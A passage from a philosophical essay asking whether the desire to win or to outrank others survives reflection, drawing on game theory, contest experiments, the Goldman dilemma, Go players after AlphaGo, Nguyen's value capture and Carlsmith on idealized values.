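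Ridge also points out that few keen chess players would say they play in order to have achievements. They would more naturally say that chess is an engaging challenge. A player who wanted a challenge still gets one when they lose, but the afternoon may have been wasted if they wanted an achievement. In Hurka's model, the loser of a close match misses the 7 for the top goal but may have been just as absorbed as the winner.

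In *Freedom and the Value of Games*, Jonathan Gingerich (2018) argues that difficulty doesn't fully explain the value of games, because games also give their players freedom. Nobody has to play, and in many games players can choose among several moves without a decisive reason for any of them. Gingerich compares chess with *The Quiet Year*, in which players draw a map of a community after an apocalypse and make up stories about its struggles. Most people would find *The Quiet Year* much easier, but its players decide what the community does, how the story goes and even what they are trying to achieve. He therefore thinks it offers more freedom than chess and is to that extent the better game.

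Trying to win can reduce this freedom. A draughts player who is determined to win and always knows the best move has nothing to decide. A weaker player may see several promising moves and pick the one that looks most fun. If freedom is part of what people want from games, they don't need to outrank each other to get it.

### Wanting to have won

Scott Kretchmar thinks views like Simon's underestimate how much athletes care about winning. Nguyen reports three arguments from Kretchmar's 2012 article. The first is that competitors want to possess the victory, so having won still matters to them afterwards. The second is that talk of cooperation sounds like something losers tell themselves after the match. The third is that sport allows redemption. A team that lost last year's final can put things right this year, which would make little sense if last year's result had stopped mattering once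 the game was over.

The remark about losers matters for reflective endorsement because people sometimes persuade themselves that they never wanted what they couldn't get. If players came to value the struggle only after losing, they might not keep that preference after reflecting honestly on where it came from. One way to check is to ask them before they know the result. Rose, whom people disliked for how much he would do to win, passes this test. Near the end of a famous game in the 1975 World Series, he told the opposing team's third-base coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. He told his manager much the same thing after his team lost.

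Nguyen answers the argument from redemption by considering a longer game. He imagines playing in an amateur football league and caring about winning over many seasons, because the losses and comebacks make an enjoyable drama. He argues that the wish to win is still a disposable end, even if it lasts beyond a single match, because he took it up for the sake of that experience and it isn't attached to his other lasting interests.

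That is possible, but a disposable end that lasts for ten years is hard to tell from an ordinary one. The difference would be easier to see if the league closed down. A player who joined another league and soon forgot the old results was probably playing for the drama, while one who still minded at seventy about a final he lost at thirty probably wanted to have won it.

Kretchmar could be right about redemption even if redemption has little to do with rank. The climber in his own example, who twice fell short of the summit, would redeem both failures by reaching it on a third attempt, and nobody would have to lose. Redemption requires that failure be possible and still matter later, and people can fail at many things on their own.

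Nguyen accepts that some people want to possess the win. He denies only that their way of playing is better, or that sport is essentially for people like them. In support, he offers what he calls a cheap shot, James Naismith's account of inventing basketball during a New England blizzard to stop a group of bored, rowdy children from roughhousing.

A player may want to win a match against a friend for reasons that have nothing to do with rank. Her desire looks positional because she can serve exactly as well as she did last week and still lose if her friend serves better. But she may want the victory as proof of how well she played, or because she has worked towards it for months and wants to finish what she started. Being ahead of her friend is part of what she wants only if she would still want to win without these reasons.

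Many athletes probably have several of these wishes at once, so Simon and Kretchmar could both be right about the same person.

### Being good and being better than others

Someone who wants to be the best wants a standing that outlasts any one match. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that the wish to compare well with others extends far beyond sport, because people can't judge how good they are at something without looking at how others do it. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 jump shots out of 150, while everyone else there can sink only 1. The whole village, including the man, thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional basketball player, arrives. The man can still sink 15 shots, but he concludes that he wasn't very good.

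Nozick also observes that people take no pride in what everybody has. Nobody feels special for having an opposable thumb, and people in the United States no longer get a sense of worth from being able to read. Students admitted to a prestigious college feel proudest in their last two months of high school. Once they arrive at college, they are surrounded by people who also got in, and they mainly feel that pride again when they go home for the holidays.

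If Nozick is right, excellence may depend on rank more than it seemed to. Anyone who wants to be good at jump shots would really want to be better at them than most people, even if they didn't think of it that way.

In *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher sets out a reply by the philosopher Andrew Mason. Boat-builders can judge their success by whether the boat floats and gets where it is going. People can also take pride in doing as well as they can. Danaher knows he will never play golf like Tiger Woods, but he can be proud of the best round he is capable of.

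Nozick had anticipated something like the golf example. He says that telling someone he has done well given his limited talents still compares him with others, but by how much of his potential he has fulfilled. Mason answers that comparing performances can't be the only way to judge whether someone did their best. If one golfer scores better than another, we can't tell from that alone whether she made more of her talent or had more of it to begin with.

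Nozick still seems to be partly right about what people mean by "good". If every child in a fishing village can build a boat that floats, building one doesn't make anybody a good boat-builder, and Danaher accepts that once everyone can do it, builders may start comparing their boats. But the basketball player could be disappointed for two reasons. West has shown him how well it is possible to shoot, and West is also better than he is. If he minds only because he now knows what good shooting looks like, reading basketball statistics would have disappointed him just as much, and he will feel no better when West leaves. If he minds being second in the village, he will feel better once West is gone.

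Someone can want to meet a standard based on what people can do, such as par in golf, without wanting to beat anyone. Nozick's argument shows that people often learn from others what to aim at, but not that they all want to be ahead.

Some people clearly want to be better than others, and Nozick doubts that removing one kind of ranking would change that. If a society made everyone equally rich, people might start judging themselves by their looks or intelligence. He suggests that a society would do better with many things to be good at and no general agreement about which matter most, so that more people could find something they did well and that some others valued.

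### Three cases that separate the wishes

If everybody in a tennis club improves by the same amount, as chess players may have done with the stronger program, they satisfy their wish to play better but not their wish to overtake a rival. Nozick discusses a larger case, Trotsky's prediction that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. He replies that this person wouldn't think he was very good and would have problems with self-esteem. Nozick may well be right about that, but the person would be able to write *Faust*, and if he wanted to do that, he would be much better off.

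Two friends have played tennis against each other for thirty years. Both have slowed down by about as much, and each still wins about half the time. If they cared only about playing excellent tennis by a fixed standard, they would enjoy each season less than the last. They may regret getting slower, but they probably want to win as much as they ever did. If so, absolute excellence can't be the only thing they want. This doesn't prove that they care about rank, because the struggle may be as good as ever, and they may now want to play well for people of sixty.

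A win by walkover doesn't show what most competitors want a win to show. Suppose a woman reaches the final of her club championship and gets the title because her rival withdraws with a sprained ankle. On Hurka's model, reaching her top goal adds nothing, because she reached it by luck. She also loses her chance to play well against a strong opponent. Athletes who value victory as the outcome of a good test against a worthy opponent, whom Torres and Hager call "resolution seekers", would presumably rather have played.

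A player who is disappointed by a walkover may still care about rank, because she may have wanted to beat her rival. That wish is as positional as the wish for a title, but it can be satisfied only if the rival is fit and trying. A player who wanted only the top line on the club's honours board would be relieved about her rival's injured ankle.

Suppose next that a runner can either win a village race in 41 minutes against a weak field or come third in a county race in 39:30, her fastest time ever. She should prefer the county race if she cares about running well, and the village race if she wants a victory. The county race is also better by the standard of the fifteen-goal pyramid if running it takes a more elaborate plan, even if she had hoped to win.

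A desire for rank could lead a runner to choose either first place in a village race or third place, with a personal best, in a county race. In the village she is compared with a few dozen neighbours. The county race includes most of the good runners for miles around, so coming third might make her one of the best in the county. Ambitious people often leave places where they are first for places where they are not. So choosing the personal best doesn't show that she is free of positional desires.

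Suppose a runner finishes two races in 39:30. She comes third in one and first in the other, because two faster runners missed their train. If she cares only about running well, she has no reason to prefer either race. If she prefers the one she won, knowing that the two absent runners would have beaten her, she seems to want the win itself or the recognition that comes with it. If she would rather have raced them and lost, she cares more about the contest than about her place in it.

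### The desire that is left over

Some players may still want to come out ahead, even apart from their wishes for excellence, struggle and a finished project. The tennis player can test whether she is one of them by imagining two equally enjoyable Saturdays on which she plays equally well. On one, she beats her friend but fails in her long-standing attempt to hold serve for a whole set. On the other, she holds serve for a whole set for the first time but loses the match. She has worked equally hard for both goals. If she doesn't mind which Saturday she gets, winning was only one goal among others. If she prefers the Saturday on which she wins, and not because of what other people will think, it is probably because she wants to finish ahead of her friend.

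A desire like this need not be mean. Nozick sorts such attitudes by how a person would rank four situations: only she has something, only the other person has it, both have it, or neither does. In tennis, a person who is competitive in his sense would rather be the only one with a reliable serve than have neither player have one, but doesn't care whether both have one or neither does. An envious person would rather that neither had one than that only the other player did. A spiteful person would rather that neither had one than that both did.

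The tennis player could have none of these attitudes and still like being ahead. She might most want to be the only one with a reliable serve, but prefer both players having one to neither, and still be pleased for her friend if he had one and she didn't. Nozick would call her begrudging for preferring to be the only one. Fredericks would say that a more generous person would most want both players to have one.

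The tennis player might well agree about serves and gladly teach her friend hers if she could, because their matches would be better. But she can't share a win with him, so wanting to win doesn't make her withhold anything they could both have had. A player can be generous about every skill in the game and still want to beat an opponent who is fit and trying to beat her.

Wanting to be the best at something, no matter what it is, is harder to defend. Ridge mentions a man who held the world record for the longest fingernails, which measured over nine metres in total. He could no longer open his left hand and said that his fingers, wrist, elbow and shoulder hurt with every heartbeat. Ridge agrees that it took great perseverance but sees no value in the achievement. It is hard to say what the man gained from having the longest nails, apart from the record and other people's interest in it.

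Nozick also noticed that wanting to be the best can seem odd when it concerns the things that matter most. He says it makes sense to want to be as wise or as enlightened as possible, but it would be bizarre to want to be more enlightened than somebody else. He suggests that the most important things may not lend themselves to comparison at all. A father who wanted to be a more loving parent than the man next door would have misunderstood what is good about being a loving parent. Wanting to beat a friend at tennis shows no such misunderstanding of the game.

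## What studies show about the wish to win

The tennis player can ask herself which of two imagined Saturdays she would prefer, but she may be wrong about her own motives. Experiments and surveys can partly check her answer. They measure what people want now, or how they feel after a contest, not what they would endorse under ideal reflection. Still, the argument from games would look weaker if studies showed that people stop caring about winning whenever there is no prize, or that those who think hardest care least.

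### Paying to win nothing

Economists often study competition with a contest that works like a raffle. Two players each bid money for a prize, and neither gets the bid back. A player's chance of winning is her bid divided by the total of both bids. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta (2016) had 184 undergraduates bid up to $10 each for a prize of $8.

A player who cares only about money should never bid more than $2. If both players bid $2, each has an even chance of winning $8 and makes $2 on average. If one of them raises her bid to $4, her chance rises to two in three, but her average profit falls to about $1.33. The students nevertheless bid $3.62 on average and made only $0.38. Such overbidding is common. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveys 30 experiments, 28 of which found significant overbidding. In the median experiment,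 bids were 72 per cent above the prediction.

Perhaps people bid too much because they like winning. If a win is worth w to each player on top of the prize v, the predicted bid in a two-player contest rises from v/4 to (v + w)/4. To produce an average bid of $3.62, w would have to be about $6.48. Beating an anonymous stranger in a raffle seems unlikely to be worth nearly as much as the $8 prize, so the high bids probably have some other cause as well.

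A more direct test of the wish to win is to offer a prize worth nothing. In a 2010 experiment that Sheremeta's survey describes, groups of four competed 30 times for a prize worth 120. They then bid for a prize worth 0, knowing they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 per cent bid something, as did 46.7 per cent of the students in the 2016 experiment. In both experiments, people who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more for the real one.

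Some participants may have bid for a prize worth nothing because the experimenter seemed to expect it, as Sheremeta points out. Others may have been confused. In 2016, students who did worse on a quiz about the rules bid more for the prize, though the correlation was weak.

Confusion also seems to explain some of the overbidding for real prizes. In one four-player contest, the predicted bid was 22.5. People who had 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, while people who had 40 bid 21.0. Someone who bids more or less at random will bid less when the limit is lower, whereas having 20 less to spend is unlikely to remove the wish to win. Sheremeta adds that people with more money may be more willing to spend it.

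Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, suspected that players overbid because they were slow to learn. In a raffle, bad bids often win and good ones often lose, so players learn little from experience. He made learning easier by dividing the prize in proportion to the bids and by telling players what other bids would have earned them. Average bids matched the prediction only when he did both. Dividing the prize also removes the chance to win outright, which could partly explain the fall in bids. But players who didn't get the extra information still overbid when the prize was divided. The model that best fitted his data allowed for some pleasure in winning, but it fitted well mainly because of how it modeled learning.

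Estimates of what a win is worth therefore need some caution. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) puts the joy of winning at about half the money prize, assuming that this joy explains all the overbidding in one of the contests. Letting the joy vary with a player's role would fit the data very well, but the paper calls that "too cheap an explanation".

The students in the 2016 experiment also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three math problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Students who got all three problems right bid an average of $2.56 for the $8 prize, and students who got all three wrong bid $4.38. The less reflective students also tended to bid more for the empty prize. Once Sheremeta took the test scores into account, bids for the empty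 prize no longer helped much to predict bids for the $8 prize.

This is some evidence that the wish to win weakens when people think, at least when winning costs money. But the test measures whether people check their first answer to an arithmetic problem, not whether they approve of their desires. A raffle is also a poor substitute for a game, because the winner hasn't overcome any challenge. A careful student could refuse to pay anything to win a raffle and still spend every Saturday trying to beat a friend at tennis.

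People who want to win a raffle may also differ in what they want. Mago and colleagues, whose results appear in Sheremeta's survey, used a model in which a player can value winning itself or ending up with more money than the others. They found that 51 per cent of players valued winning and 67 per cent behaved as though they wanted to be ahead in money. Wanting to be ahead in money is closer to wanting a bigger house than the neighbours have.

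When two players could talk beforehand, they usually agreed to bid almost nothing. Most of them apparently weren't very attached to the contest and were glad of a way out. This made them more like neighbours competing over the size of their houses than like friends playing tennis, so the raffle seems to be better evidence about competition people would like to escape than about competition they would choose.

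### Whether competing spoils the fun

People might want to win and still enjoy an activity less when they compete at it. In *When Trying to Win*, Deci, Betley and colleagues (1981) had people solve interesting puzzles next to someone of the same sex secretly working with the researchers. Half tried to solve the puzzles faster than the other person, and the rest just worked as quickly as they could. Competing reduced intrinsic motivation (interest in an activity for its own sake), particularly among women. *Negative Effects of Competition on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* reports a similar result for participants told to beat the others, compared with participants told to do well and look for new ways of doing the task, but the study had only 23 participants, so it adds little evidence.

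Researchers often measure intrinsic motivation by watching whether people return to an activity when nobody is asking them to. This measure may underestimate how much people enjoy competing. Someone who enjoyed racing to solve puzzles has no particular reason to solve more alone once the race is over, just as Nguyen's friends have no reason to keep collecting green tokens after the game.

Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci (1996) used this measure but also asked people how interested they were and how much they enjoyed themselves. Participants again solved puzzles alongside someone of the same sex, under one of five conditions. Winners became more interested than losers because winning made them feel more competent. Whether the researchers put them under pressure also mattered. If winners mainly enjoy finding out that they are good at something, they want something close to what Robert Simon thought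 competitors want. But in a puzzle race, people may judge how good they are mostly by whether they beat the other person.

*Intrinsic Motivation, Psychological Needs, and Competition* (2021) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Contests often provide a suitable challenge and immediate feedback, which people enjoy, but they can also bring pressure and bad news. Pressure reduces interest when people feel that somebody else is controlling what they do. A friendly match would therefore be very different from one that a child plays while her father shouts from the touchline. Moller, Kornfield and Lu (2024) also describe the findings as complex and mixed, and say that competition tends to do harm when it distracts people from the game itself.

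It is not even clear that competition improves performance. Murayama and Elliot (2012), in *The competition–performance relation*, used a meta-analysis of earlier studies to test the idea that competition has two opposite effects. *Motivational dynamics underlying competition*, a later chapter on the same idea, explains that trying to do better than others improves performance, while trying to avoid doing worse than others harms it. These effects often cancel out, so competition can seem to make little or no difference.

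Both aims are positional, but a player might endorse only one of them. The tennis player could be happy with her hope of finishing ahead but wish she could get rid of her dread of finishing behind. She may not be able to keep the hope without the dread.

In most of these experiments the researchers decided who would compete. People who join a tennis club choose to compete, perhaps because they enjoy it. In an experiment with a word game, people who were keen on achievement enjoyed competing more than people who were less keen. The average result for all participants therefore can't show whether people who choose to compete are right to do so.

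### Dying for a gold medal

The best-known evidence on how badly athletes want to win comes from the Goldman dilemma. In surveys between 1982 and 1995, Goldman asked elite athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed sporting success but killed them five years later, and about half reportedly said yes. If that were true, many athletes would have a wish to win that few people could endorse after careful thought.

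The claim that about half of elite athletes would take a drug that guaranteed victory but killed them within five years is probably untrue. *Dying to Win* (Moston and colleagues, 2017) found that people had accepted the story uncritically for three decades and embellished it. *Would you dope?* (Connor and Mazanov, 2009) reports a random telephone survey of 250 Australians, only two of whom accepted the bargain. This made athletes look very unusual until Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013), in *Would they dope?*, asked competitors at an elite track and field meeting in North America. Only 2 out of 212 accepted, about the same proportion as among the general public.

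Attitudes to doping may have changed since Goldman's surveys, so the later figure doesn't prove that his was wrong. It also doesn't show that athletes care little about winning, since most people who want a happy marriage would refuse to die in five years to get one.

The drug also offers athletes a kind of victory they don't want. In interviews described by Adelphi University, athletes didn't believe a pill could replace training, and thought taking one would undermine a lifetime of hard work. Gradually becoming an elite athlete mattered to them as much as being one. An athlete like this might turn down a guaranteed win even if the pill were harmless, just as the finalist in the club championship would rather play than win by a walkover.

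The athletes also saw winning as a way to justify what they, their parents and their coaches had already put into the sport. This reason may hold up less well on reflection. A swimmer who realises at twenty-five that she keeps racing mainly because her parents spent years driving her to the pool may decide to stop.

Retired athletes are in a better position to judge, because they know what they gave up for their careers and how long the pleasure of winning lasted. But their hindsight also falls short of ideal reflection, because someone who has spent twenty years on a sport has a strong motive to believe it was worth it. A survey of former champions would also leave out people who quit at sixteen because they hated the sport, and they may have the opposite view.

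### Chess and Go after machines overtook people

Interest in chess has grown since Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, and people still compete to be world champion, even though machines can now beat the best human players at chess and Go. If people had played mainly in the hope of being the best of all players, human or not, they would probably have lost interest once that became impossible.

The most likely explanation is that players compare themselves only with other people. Sprinters don't feel beaten by cars, and Nozick's villager would probably have minded Jerry West more than a machine that sank every jump shot. A chess player can still hope to be the best after a program overtakes her, because she never included the program in the ranking.

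People also seem to enjoy a game more when they think their opponent is human. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, combined 25 comparisons from nine studies and found a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. If enjoyment follows a bell curve, a random person playing a human would have about a two in three chance of enjoying the game more than a random person playing a computer. The studies measured enjoyment in very different ways, from questionnaires to whether players asked for another game.

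In six of the nine studies, the researchers deceived players about who their opponent was. In five of those six, a computer controlled the opponent even when players thought they were facing a person, so the quality of the opponent's play can't easily explain the whole difference. Borge's imagined users of an experience machine would likewise enjoy beating opponents who weren't there. The players evidently wanted something, not necessarily rank, that a program could give them only by deceiving them.

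The Go champion Lee Sedol is a partial exception to the idea that players leave machines out of their rankings. He lost four of his five games against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. In an interview with Yeon Ji-an (2026), published in Korean as *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, he called himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He had learned Go as an art, which he thinks should have no right answers, but players were now in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had also hoped to advance the game and inspire others by leading the way. Once he had to follow the machines, he felt his work as a player had lost its meaning.

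Lee said he missed the chance to be the first to discover things about Go, though he could still have beaten many human players. So machines can take away an achievement that people value without changing anyone's rank among people. An amateur who never expected to advance the game would lose much less in this way.

Lee said he would of course play AlphaGo again if he could go back to 2016. He considers it a great honour to have been the first to face it, and regrets only that he knew so little about AI and prepared so poorly. This is one man's hindsight about one match, but he lost that match and has had ten years to think about it.

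Other players have benefited from AI. Lee told an audience in 2026 that the more people study AI, the faster they improve. *AI Advances After AlphaGo*, an article in Korean by Jang Min-kwon (2026), reports that he described the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, the current world number one, as the distance between heaven and earth. The Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that he also said AI has widened the differences between professionals, because the top players use it better. A mid-ranked professional may therefore be playing better than ever while being further than ever from the top.

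In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Jeong Myeong-jin (2026) explains in a Korean article, *Ten Years After AlphaGo*, that Shin was allowed to place two stones on the board before play began because the machine was stronger. Shin lost the first game, won the second with a strategy he had spent more than a month preparing, and then won the series.

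Two extra stones gave Shin a very hard game that he had a chance of winning. Winning with that handicap couldn't show that he was better than KataGo, and he didn't need a machine to show that he was better than other people. But PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented his victory as a human first, a distinction that no other player can now have.

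## From endorsed games to endorsed rank

The tennis player can learn that people bid for worthless prizes and that machines outplay everybody, and still want to beat her friend on Saturday. She may also approve of wanting this, whether she is after excellence, the victory itself or a place above him. But it isn't yet clear whether she approves of the match, her wish to win it, or being the better player.

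### What a player approves of

She can tell these apart by imagining losing each one. If the club sold its courts, there would be no match. If a pill removed her wish to win, the match could go ahead but would probably be dull. If everyone forgot the results of earlier matches, she would lose only her standing. A player could be heartbroken about losing the courts and hardly care about losing her standing.

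In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. Two addicts may crave the same drug, though one is glad of the craving and the other desperately wants to be rid of it. Frankfurt also described wanting to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug.

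Unlike the doctor, the tennis player wants to act on her desire, because wishing to win makes her run after a drop shot. She therefore endorses that wish more fully than the doctor endorses his craving. But she can welcome it without thinking it good to rank above her friend, just as the doctor can welcome his craving without thinking any better of the drug.

People can also approve of a practice without welcoming the desires that sustain it. A reporter may value a free press, know that it works partly because reporters want to publish before their rivals, and still wish she cared less about being first. She would be content if something else got the news out as quickly.

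Tennis is a more favourable case because nothing else can quite replace the wish to win. Even so, a player who approves of tennis is committed only to wanting to win while she plays, not to approving of rank for its own sake.

### Five differences between a match and a career

Someone might argue that if it is acceptable for a woman to want to beat her friend at tennis, it is also acceptable for her to want to earn more than he does. The analogy holds only if earning shares the features that make the tennis acceptable. Both players chose to play, either can stop, each match starts at love-all, and the result matters little and harms nobody else.

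Tyssedal's ten job-seekers never chose to compete, since they need work and there are only three good jobs. Other contests for status look more voluntary. In *The Score*, Nguyen (2026) describes two rankings, one of philosophy departments and one of journals, that have no official authority. He went to graduate school to find out whether life had a meaning, then spent years writing small technical articles to do well in those rankings. Before he saw the rankings, he wanted respect only from a few philosophers he thought were cool. He doesn't seem to have decided to compete, though nobody forced him to.

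Institutional scores are also harder to leave than games. In the Tanner Humanities Center podcast episode *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen says the vast difference between them is simply that people can stop playing a game. Someone who dislikes poker can take up chess, but a student can't opt out of having a grade average. When Nguyen once stopped grading his introductory classes, grades in other classes still affected how his students spent their time. According to the University of Utah's *A Philosopher and Fly Fisherman’s Take on Games*, students told him that they loved the class but couldn't justify coming, because they had hard engineering classes to study for.

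Wealth, unlike a tennis score, doesn't reset to zero. If one person has $1 million and another has $100,000, and both sums grow at 5 per cent a year, the gap widens from $900,000 to about $1.47 million in ten years without either person doing anything. The equivalent in tennis would be to give last week's winner a head start that grew every week.

The stakes differ most for people with little money, who may lose a home if they lose a job. This difference would shrink in a world like Danaher's, where nobody worries about rent, but the harm to bystanders might not. The man in Marx's small house entered no contest and still feels worse when the palace goes up. In another example, a magazine ranking rewarded law schools for rejecting a high share of applicants, and Nguyen writes that many schools therefore spent money encouraging unlikely candidates to apply so that they could reject more people.

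This does not count against every contest for status. A village prize for the best garden is plainly about status, but the gardeners enter willingly, start again each spring and give passers-by something to look at. The wish to win it is about as likely to survive reflection as the wish to win at tennis, and much more likely to than the wish to own the biggest house in the village.

### Professional sport as a counterexample

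Professional sport fails several of these conditions, and plenty of people who know this still love it. Players' livelihoods depend on results, rich clubs carry their money over from one season to the next, and a town may help pay for a stadium that many of its residents never enter. Nguyen says that where basketball is the only way out of poverty, it is still a game, but external pressures lock the players into it. If people can endorse professional sport despite all this, a contest for income can't be unacceptable merely because it fails the same conditions.

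This is a fair point, though popularity isn't the same as endorsement after reflection, and some supporters might change their minds if they knew more about the injuries. Supporters also seem to care about the conditions that sport fails to meet. Leagues reset every team's points to zero each season, and few people would want last year's champions to start thirty points ahead. Many leagues also limit what clubs can spend on players, and some let weak teams choose first among new recruits.

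Supporters also get something from the contest, whereas onlookers get nothing when two neighbours extend their houses. Competition in business can be defended in a similar way. If two supermarkets lower their prices to outsell each other, shoppers have a good reason to approve, because their food is cheaper. But they needn't approve of either owner's wish to be the richest grocer in the country, just as a football supporter needn't approve of a striker's wish to be the best-paid player in the league.

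Nguyen would put more weight on choice than on the other conditions. He thinks people can devote their whole lives to one game and still be playing, as long as they chose it. On this view, a footballer who could happily have become a lawyer is closer to playing than one who had no other way to earn a living.

### When the score leaves the game

*The Score*, from the podcast 99% Invisible, uses the historian Johan Huizinga's phrase "magic circle" for the boundary that separates a game from ordinary life. People can care intensely about points inside the circle and forget them afterwards. Nguyen worries about scores that have no such boundary.

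Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, calls the result value capture, which happens when people or groups adopt a value from outside as their own without adapting it to their circumstances. For example, two friends of a relative of his wore step counters on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals.

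Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among prospective law students. Before a magazine began ranking law schools, choosing one often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some cared about rank only because employers also read the ranking, and Nguyen doesn't count this as capture because those students still had their own goals. The United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life had a similar effect on governments, although it carried no reward and came with a long report on how crude it was.

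Publishing a list can therefore be enough to give people a desire for rank that they didn't have before. That desire may also pass Frankfurt's test. A student who has come to measure success by the ranking will probably also use it to decide whether she approves of wanting to rank highly. Nguyen says that people who merely respond to incentives can step back and assess them, but that captured people have lost the standpoint they would need to do so.

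They can sometimes get it back. One woman who heard Nguyen speak realised that she had been chasing scores without asking whether they mattered to her, and set her phone to display "Is this the game you really want to be playing?" Nguyen stopped caring about the philosophy rankings after a few years, then joined Twitter and began to care about going viral. These anecdotes come from someone with a theory to support, but they suggest that a wish for rank that began with a published list may be especially likely to fade when people learn where it came from.

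Games can capture people as well. Nguyen spent years grinding for more wins at poker before he saw it was making him miserable, and he thinks sport captures plenty of high-school athletes. But a player can usually change the game. When Nguyen found it tedious to keep trying harder climbing routes, he switched to moderate ones and repeated them until he could climb them smoothly. He told his interviewer, Kat Johnson, that players are free to modify scores like this as long as their games are fairly disconnected from massive institutions. By contrast, a law school that invented its own ranking would still have to worry about the magazine's.

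### A billionaire who plays for the score

A billionaire who treats wealth as a score is a harder case. He has far more money than he can spend, and says he competes with other billionaires for fun. They all entered willingly, any of them could retire tomorrow, and losing $10 billion wouldn't change his daily life. His rivalry seems to have much of what makes the tennis acceptable.

A billionaire's pursuit of wealth may not be a game in Suits's sense, because players of a game accept unnecessary obstacles. Suits's businessman Lovegold gave up profit to keep a rival going, but a billionaire who takes every legal advantage has accepted no such obstacle. He could ask himself how he would feel about an inheritance that put him first overnight. If he loves the contest, coming first that way should feel as hollow as winning by walkover.

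He could also ask whether he would object to a tax that took nine-tenths of every billionaire's fortune. If he and his two main rivals had $200 billion, $120 billion and $40 billion, they would be left with $20 billion, $12 billion and $4 billion. Their order and the ratios between their fortunes would stay the same, so someone who cared only about the score would have little reason to object. If he does object, he probably wants something else that the money gives him, such as control of his companies or influence over governments. He can't defend wanting those things by pointing out that people enjoy games.

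The billionaire might reply that the contest is exciting only because the money is real. Lee Trevino said something similar about playing for five dollars with two in his pocket, but Trevino, unlike the billionaire, couldn't afford to lose.

The bystanders are a bigger problem. If the billionaire closes a factory to get ahead of a rival, thousands of people may lose their jobs over a contest they never entered. Nguyen complains that people who make themselves miserable and harm others to maximise a stock portfolio seem sensible and adult, while people who happily write fan fiction together have to justify themselves. The billionaire may enjoy himself more than those investors, but he has more to justify than the fan-fiction writers.

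If he went into business for the joy of it and now cares only about the total, Nguyen would call him captured. If he still loves the work and uses the total to keep himself interested, he is more like a striving player. But a striving player should be willing to keep score with something that matters less to other people.

### What learning the origins would do

A more general objection is that the wish to be the best probably comes from our ancestors' pursuit of status. Evolution would have favoured this wish whether or not rank was worth having, so the strength of the wish is poor evidence that rank is worth having.

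The usual reply is that a desire's origin doesn't determine whether it is worth having. Parents' love for their children presumably has the same kind of history, and hardly anybody thinks less of it for that reason. The objection removes one piece of evidence in favour of rank but isn't evidence against it.

The objection is weaker still if a thing is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would want it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines this view in an essay on the limits of idealized values, points out that if it is right, there is no independent truth about value for an unreliable process to miss. In that case, the origin of a desire matters only if learning about it would change what the person wants.

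Learning where a desire came from would sometimes undermine it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. Betty presumably thought she cared about the cause for its own sake. A tennis player who hears about her ancestors needn't have been wrong about anything, so she has less reason to change.

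In the comments on a 2026 forum post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one commenter suggests that Hitler, if he knew everything, would see that his reasons for hating Jews were false but might keep the hatred because he enjoyed feeling superior. Another replies that whether he was superior is a question of fact, and that he could learn he wasn't.

If the second commenter is right, reflection would not affect every wish to be the best in the same way. A woman who wins a tennis match 6–4, 6–4 did play better that day, and no further information will change that. A man who thinks his salary makes him a better person than his neighbour is mistaken, and he may stop enjoying it when he realises this. But a man who likes being richer and draws no conclusions from it has no mistake to correct.

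### Different ways of reflecting

People's values conflict, so idealizing them means resolving those conflicts as well as supplying facts. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to do this. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, and has to decide whether proper reflection includes reading it. Before reading it she would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it enlightening.

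The order in which people learn things may also matter. Suppose one copy of the tennis player spends five years training with people who live for titles and then five years working in a hospice, while another does the same in reverse. By the end they have had the same experiences, but they might still disagree about how much it matters to be the best. Each might also approve of the route she took, but that would do little to show which of them is right, since, as Carlsmith observes, a process that brainwashed someone could easily leave them approving of it.

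Carlsmith also questions the priority that many accounts give to what we want to want. In one of his examples, Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't. Both are desires, and Carlsmith asks what gives one of them authority over the other. The question is harder when the ambition is less nasty than Harriet's, because we are less tempted to side with the wish to be rid of it. A man may love being first at work and be ashamed of it because his parents taught him never to show off. Reflection would remove either the ambition or the shame, depending on the procedure he used.

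Carlsmith grants that different reflection procedures may agree on many things. Few of the versions of a person they produce would want to eat bricks, for example. Friendly matches are a good candidate for agreement, because a player can value them with or without caring about rank. The wish to be the best is a weaker candidate, because its appeal seems to depend heavily on the people someone has spent time with.

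### Whether a ruthless leader would still want to be first

People who have fought their way to national power presumably care about rank more than most. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even such a leader would want mostly benign things if he were secure, could learn any fact and could make himself wiser. Habryka is applying to one man a proposal that Yudkowsky made for humanity as a whole. He mainly claims that the result would be better than the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal or a current language model, which is a low standard.

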